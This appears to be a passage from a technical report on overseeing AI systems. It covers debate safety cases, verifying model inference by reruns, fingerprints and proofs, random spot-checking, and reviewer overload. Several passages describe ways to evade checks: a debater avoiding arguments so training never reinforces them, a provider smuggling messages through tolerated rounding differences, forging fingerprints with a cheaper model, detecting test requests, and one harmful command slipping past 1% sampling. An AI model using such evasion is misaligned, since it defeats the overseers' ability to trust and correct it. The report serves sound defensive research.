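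A learner that sees the right answer after each round is much less affected by errors in that feedback. If *k* of those answers are wrong, it makes about *k* + √(*kd*) + *d* mistakes, where *d* now measures the difficulty of the ordinary learning problem. For *d* = 20 and *k* = 100, this is about 165 mistakes, compared with 2,000 for debate, ignoring constant factors in both. A judge who is wrong in 1% of 10,000 debates makes 100 errors, and so could cause wrong answers in about 20% of the debates.

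A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose that either every answer is yes or every answer is no, so the debaters only need to learn which. Each debater has two possible arguments, which makes four combinations. For each question, one of the four leads the judge to the wrong verdict even when the judge follows the rules, and the debaters don't know which one. They can still learn the answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, because most verdicts are correct.

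If the judge is also wrong in a third of the debates, only 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the verdicts are right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Lechner and colleagues constructed these examples as worst cases, and a language model with extensive prior knowledge may recover from wrong verdicts more easily. But the human judges in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment were wrong far more than 1% of the time. Developers should therefore measure how judges' mistakes affect the trained model rather than assume that a judge who is usually right is good enough.

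### From winning debates to an honest system

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the debate safety case from the UK's AI Security Institute, Marie Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
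- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors in this kind of work.

The company has the most control over the last claim, because it chooses what work the agent does. An occasional false result does little harm if other researchers repeat the important experiments, but one false answer about whether a dangerous system is secure could be disastrous. To support the claim about honesty during use, the company would keep training the agent on debates about its actual work, so it would have to pay for judgements for as long as the agent runs.

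Win rates against strong opponents are some evidence that the agent has become good at debate, but they don't show that it has tried every important strategy. A model could even avoid certain arguments on purpose so that training never reinforces them. The safety case therefore needs a guarantee that the agent has explored enough, and nobody yet knows how to provide one for a large language model.

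The weakest claim is probably that good debaters are honest. It holds only if judges decide the last step correctly, honest arguments don't look like obfuscated ones, and training gets close to the equilibrium in the proofs. The Proposer with the conceding opponent is an extreme example of failure, since it wins every debate and is always wrong. Developers can test for this on questions with known answers, but an agent may behave differently on the questions they want to use debate for, which nobody else can answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even an honest debater may pursue other aims by choosing which true things to say.

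## When is recomputation the better check, and how much checking can an overseer afford?

An overseer that has the resources to repeat a computation can rerun the program on the same input and compare the results. It may then not need a proof, a debate or a trained verifier. A match shows that the stated computation gives this output, but the output may still be false. For example, if a bank's model approves a loan because it misreads a salary of $30,000 as $300,000, a faithful rerun will repeat the mistake and approve the loan again.

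In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents supplied code that reproduced every result they reported, so anyone could have confirmed their numbers. But an author of one of the original papers rejected the agent's version because its conclusion didn't follow from those numbers. The agent had tested a few signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

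A rerun is still useful when the overseer doubts that the stated computation took place. A customer who pays for answers from a particular model can't see which model produced them. The provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights with fewer bits) or add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely words, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

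### Why an honest rerun may not match

As in refereed delegation, rounding can make honest results differ when computers add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it first adds the two 4s to get 8 and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

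A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A tiny rounding difference can change which token scores highest, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave the same model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the lab's explanation, which is that a server handles several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

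One solution is to make the computation exactly repeatable. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that reruns disputed requests in full and checks whether the outputs are identical. This works only if honest reruns match to the last bit. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating text quickly in the usual way, then replaying the tokens in groups of a fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. Results can also differ between types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for a model's linear layers, which do its matrix multiplications.

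The overseer can also reproduce the provider's rounding without changing the provider's software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that common software for running models is deterministic if the overseer knows enough about the original run, including the batch, and the software avoids one type of operation whose order can vary. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so the overseer doesn't need identical hardware. Exact matching matters most when the provider wants to hide something, because such a provider can use any small differences the overseer tolerates to smuggle out a message or conceal unreported work.

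### Allowing for small differences

Reruns differ slightly, and Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures by how much. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random. To make the same random choices, the provider and the overseer agree on a seed, a number that determines all of them.

Suppose the model gives three possible next words the scores 5.0, 4.6 and 1.0, and the seed adds 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3, 5.2 and 1.9, so the overseer expects the first word. If the provider returned the second word, the gap between its total and the first word's is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it returned the third, the gap is 3.4, and rounding is very unlikely to be the cause. The overseer averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with what honest providers produce.

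In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. With a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the test almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the advertised 16-bit version after 300 tokens. Less drastic changes usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. When the deviation is small, more than 95% of tokens may still match the correct model's, so evidence builds up slowly.

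The test result therefore applies to a batch of text, which may contain many answers. This makes the test well suited to detecting a provider that always uses a cheaper model, but much less useful for deciding whether a provider tampered with one short answer.

The overseer also has to decide which differences count as honest. For one of the three models tested, a widely used software library differed from the reference about as much as a version with compressed memory. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the library from their main comparison for that model. When they pooled results from different chips, the basic test did not reliably detect the two smallest faults in that model.

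Checking a text takes less time than writing it. The model writes tokens one after another, but the overseer already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this makes checking three to five times faster. The overseer needs the model's weights and hardware that can run it, so a customer can't use this method on a model whose weights are secret.

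### Comparing fingerprints

A provider can also save a fingerprint of the numbers inside the network while it generates the text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer after every 32 tokens and encodes them as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. Storing the whole layer for each of the 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

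The overseer runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the 128 values. A computer stores each value as a number multiplied by a power of two, and the main test counts how many of the powers differ. At most 28 of the 128 differed between honest runs on different chips or with different software. At least 67 differed after a change to the prompt, and at least 125 differed with the wrong model. A limit of 38 therefore separated honest from dishonest runs without error. Making the fingerprints took the provider about a quarter of a millisecond per token, and each check took 81 milliseconds.

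These results cover fairly large changes. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and expect slight changes to a prompt or the weights to be harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues designed another fingerprint that detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. It compresses the internal values with a random projection and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

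A more basic weakness of a fingerprint is that it doesn't show where the text came from. A provider can write any text, run it through the correct model, and send a valid fingerprint. It can also have a cheap model write the answer and use the expensive one only to make the fingerprint, which still saves money because processing a finished text is faster than generating it. Token-DiFR catches both because it checks whether the model would have generated these tokens with this seed.

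### How many outputs should the overseer recheck?

Rerunning every output roughly doubles the cost of using a model, though the increase is somewhat smaller if the overseer can process the finished text instead of generating it again. Most proposals therefore call for rechecking a random sample. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained with the help of computers that its developers didn't control. The developers used TOPLOC to check the text these computers generated, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. The computers' operators couldn't know which batches the developers would check.

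If the overseer rechecks each output with probability *p*, and *k* outputs are false, it catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This assumes that a recheck always recognises a false output. For *p* = 1%:

| False outputs | Chance of catching at least one | Average number that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.9 |
| 100 | 63% | 99 |
| 300 | 95% | 297 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 990 |

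Sampling works well against a fault that affects many outputs. If 300 of 30,000 outputs are false, the overseer will probably find one and can then recheck all the others. This is enough if a false output does little harm before the overseer finds it.

Random rechecking is a poor defence against a single disastrous output. Suppose one of the 30,000 outputs is a command that sends a company's passwords to a stranger. Rechecking 1% of the outputs has a 1% chance of finding the command, and a 95% chance would require rechecking 28,500. The company should recheck every output that could do serious damage before acting on it. If there are 500 of these, checking them all along with 1% of the rest takes about 795 checks. But somebody has to recognise the dangerous outputs in advance, and a dangerous command that looks harmless would end up in the group where only 1% are rechecked.

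Penalties can make sampling more effective. If a provider saves one cent by using a cheaper model for a request and the overseer rechecks 1% of requests, a fine of more than $1 for each false output it catches makes cheating unprofitable. This deters a company that wants to save money, but a saboteur who needs to succeed only once may be willing to pay the fine.

The provider also mustn't be able to recognise a test. Customers can already check open models without a shared seed by asking for the most likely token every time. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could use the right model for these requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

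### Can a proof replace the rerun?

A succinct argument lets an overseer check a network's output without rerunning the network and, in some systems, without seeing its weights. Until recently this was practical only for small models, but two systems from November 2026 handle much larger ones.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a fixed model produced a given text, including every random choice. For Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve covers a larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. When FlashProve handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, it processes about 111 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds per window. Its proofs take up about 18.8 megabytes and hide the weights.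 By default, though, each proof checks only one token, the most likely one after the window.

The next table compares Sable with two other systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for zkLLM, a system from 2024, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run with Llama-2-70B. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times are only roughly comparable.

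| System | Parameters | What it proves | Prover's time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | one whole inference | 6.5 minutes | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | a sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds |
| Seal, Then Sample | 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts of one inference | 13.9 hours | 4.34 MiB | 46 seconds |

The last row combines proofs with sampling. The prover commits to all 163 parts of the computation but proves only five. If the verifier picks the five at random after the commitment, a single false part has about a 3% chance of being picked. Committing and proving took about 21 minutes of the 13.9 hours. Nearly all the rest went into running the model in a form suitable for proof, so speeding that up would save much more time than proving fewer parts.

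*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a still lighter check, in which the verifier examines only the values along a path through the network. The check takes about 12 milliseconds and uses a proof of about 3.4 megabytes.

The proofs take a lot of computation and memory. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are designed for approximate 8- or 16-bit arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic in a field. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. One prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a single step of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, and the work fitted on one chip only because the prover handled the layers one at a time.

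Exact arithmetic also changes the model. Solberg replaced all of the model's rounded arithmetic with integers, and the integer version had the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test, so the differences may rarely matter to users. But the proof covers only the integer version, so a provider that serves the original hasn't proved what its customers receive.

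### Who pays for the check?

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. The provider pays this cost, about 6.4 cents for the 4,096-token sequence, and may pass it on to customers. The verifier has to download the proof and check it, which takes 19 seconds on one processor core. With recomputation, the provider does almost no extra work, but the verifier needs the weights and a powerful chip.

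Papers sometimes confuse the time needed to make a proof with the time needed to check it. Ong et al. list 803 seconds as the time needed to check a zkLLM proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, which would make the method too slow for a limited overseer. Karvonen et al. and Xia et al. give this as the time needed to make the proof.

For an overseer who has the weights and a suitable chip, rerunning the model is often better than checking a proof. Based on Sable's figures, computing the 4,096 tokens took about two seconds, so rerunning the integer model on the same chip would be faster than checking the proof on one processor core. It would also avoid the 92.5 seconds of proving. The rerun would match exactly, because the order of additions doesn't change the result in integer arithmetic.

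A proof is better if the overseer has no such chip or if the weights are secret. It also helps when many people need to check the same output, since they can all use one proof. Sable isn't suitable for secret weights, which Solberg estimates would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides them, but its commitment to the weights limits it to 688,127 batches.

A provider can also prove only a random sample of its answers. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the original answer, proving 1% of requests would add about 50% to the total computation, while proving one in 5,000 would add 1%. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes this approach and reports an overhead of about 1%. Its proofs cover a statistical measure of how far the answers differ from the claimed model's, so they allow for rounding but don't establish that any particular answer is exact.

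An overseer can also check a computation without a proof. If two competing providers run it, the overseer can use refereed delegation and redo only the step they dispute. Special hardware can also attest to the program it ran, which is fast but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

The following table compares the main methods in this report.

| Method | Verifier's time | Human judgements | Prover's extra work | What the overseer must trust |
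|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | one pass over the certificate, which can be very long | none per answer, but someone has to vet the specification | from almost none to far more than finding the answer | the checker and the specification |
| Interactive proof | little more than reading the input, if the computation is shallow | none, if no step needs judgement | a constant multiple of the computation in the best versions | the program, the input and the unpredictability of the challenges |
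| Succinct argument | seconds for the language models above | none, or about 90 for a claim that tolerates 5% false answers | 41 to 50 times the computation in Sable | the program, the input and the hash function |
| Debate | short, if the judge sees only the disputed step | from one to many thousands, depending on the protocol and on how much people's answers vary | a second system, and an argument that people could check | the judge's verdict on the last step, and an opponent that is able and willing to object |
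| Recomputation | as long as the original for a full rerun, 1% of that for a 1% sample | none | almost none | the overseer's copy of the program and weights, and the secrecy of the sample |

The entries in the third column assume that the overseer only wants to know whether a program gave a certain output. If it wants to know whether a contract is fair, recomputation and ordinary proofs don't remove any of the human work.

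### Can people keep up?

If a claim can be false only when at least 5% of the answers behind it are false, a reviewer can check it with 90 spot checks, which take three hours at two minutes each. One reviewer working 40 hours a week could therefore check about 13 such claims a week. Judging all 10,000 answers behind a single claim would take the same reviewer 333 hours, or more than eight weeks. Checking a contract that one bad passage can ruin takes nearly that long, unless a debater or a program can point to the passage.

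People may also check less carefully when they have more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague can review before it takes effect.

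The company reached its goal after ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

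The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentage did. If the company had 1,000 pull requests a month at first, 110 got no human review. With 3,100 a month, about 990 got none, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review, and most of the extra changes got only a quick approval.

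He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes dropped slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow up AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures can miss security holes and faults that take months to appear. The study also covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using it.

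Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI projects on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review.

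Automated reviewers could relieve people of some of this work, but someone would then have to check the reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid. The survey results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by the larger volume of AI-written code. However, the correlations in the survey can't establish cause and effect, since overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt AI review.

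Judging research takes far longer than two minutes. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents six days and $3,000 of model usage, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The reviewers may have been biased, since they had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers, but Kirgis and colleagues consider both papers unambiguously poor.

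Each review needed an expert on the exact question and took days, which is why the study covers only two papers. If a review takes two days, an expert working full time could finish about 110 in a year. An AI company could produce that many papers in a week by running 110 agents at once.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers. In about fifteen rounds of review, the reviewer built into the experiment never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The result would be encouraging if the reviewer could also recognise good work.

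### How many accepted claims are false?

The share of accepted claims that are false depends on both the check's error rate and how many claims were false to begin with. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, 900 of them false, and the overseer makes 90 spot checks on each one. About 1% of the false claims pass, and we assume all the true ones do. The overseer then accepts 100 true claims and about nine false ones, so about 8% of the accepted claims are false. If 990 of the 1,000 claims had been false, it would have accepted ten true claims and about ten false ones.

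In general, let *f* be the share of claims that are false at the start, *s* the chance that a false claim passes and *c* the chance that a true claim passes. The share of accepted claims that are false is

*fs* / (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*c*).

The table applies this formula to three checks. The first is a judge who is right about 58% of true claims and 58% of false ones, which is roughly how accurate people were after Carro and colleagues' debates. The last is a protocol that accepts every true claim and has a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

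| False at the start | Judge who is right 58% of the time | 90 spot checks | Soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 7% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 42% | 1% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 87% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | less than 1 in 10 billion |

The judge in the second column barely changes the share of false claims, so an overseer who relied on this judge would mostly be relying on the AI system. The protocol in the last column works well even if nearly every claim is false. This is a strong reason to use a certificate or a proof wherever the question allows one, especially for a system that can make thousands of attempts with little compute.

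The share of submissions that are bad can also rise without anyone noticing. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate many papers, submit them all for peer review and report only the acceptances. If a larger share of submissions are bad, a larger share of accepted papers will be bad too, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Peer review is also quite noisy. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

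An overseer can estimate what share of claims are false at the start by choosing some at random before any filtering and examining them as thoroughly as possible. If most are false, extra checks are very valuable. Doubling the spot checks from 90 to 180 takes six hours per claim instead of three and lets through about one false claim in 10,000. When 99% of claims are false at the start, this reduces the share of accepted claims that are false from about 50% to 1%. When only 1% are false at the start, it reduces that share from 0.01% to 0.0001%, and the overseer could probably use the extra three hours per claim better elsewhere.
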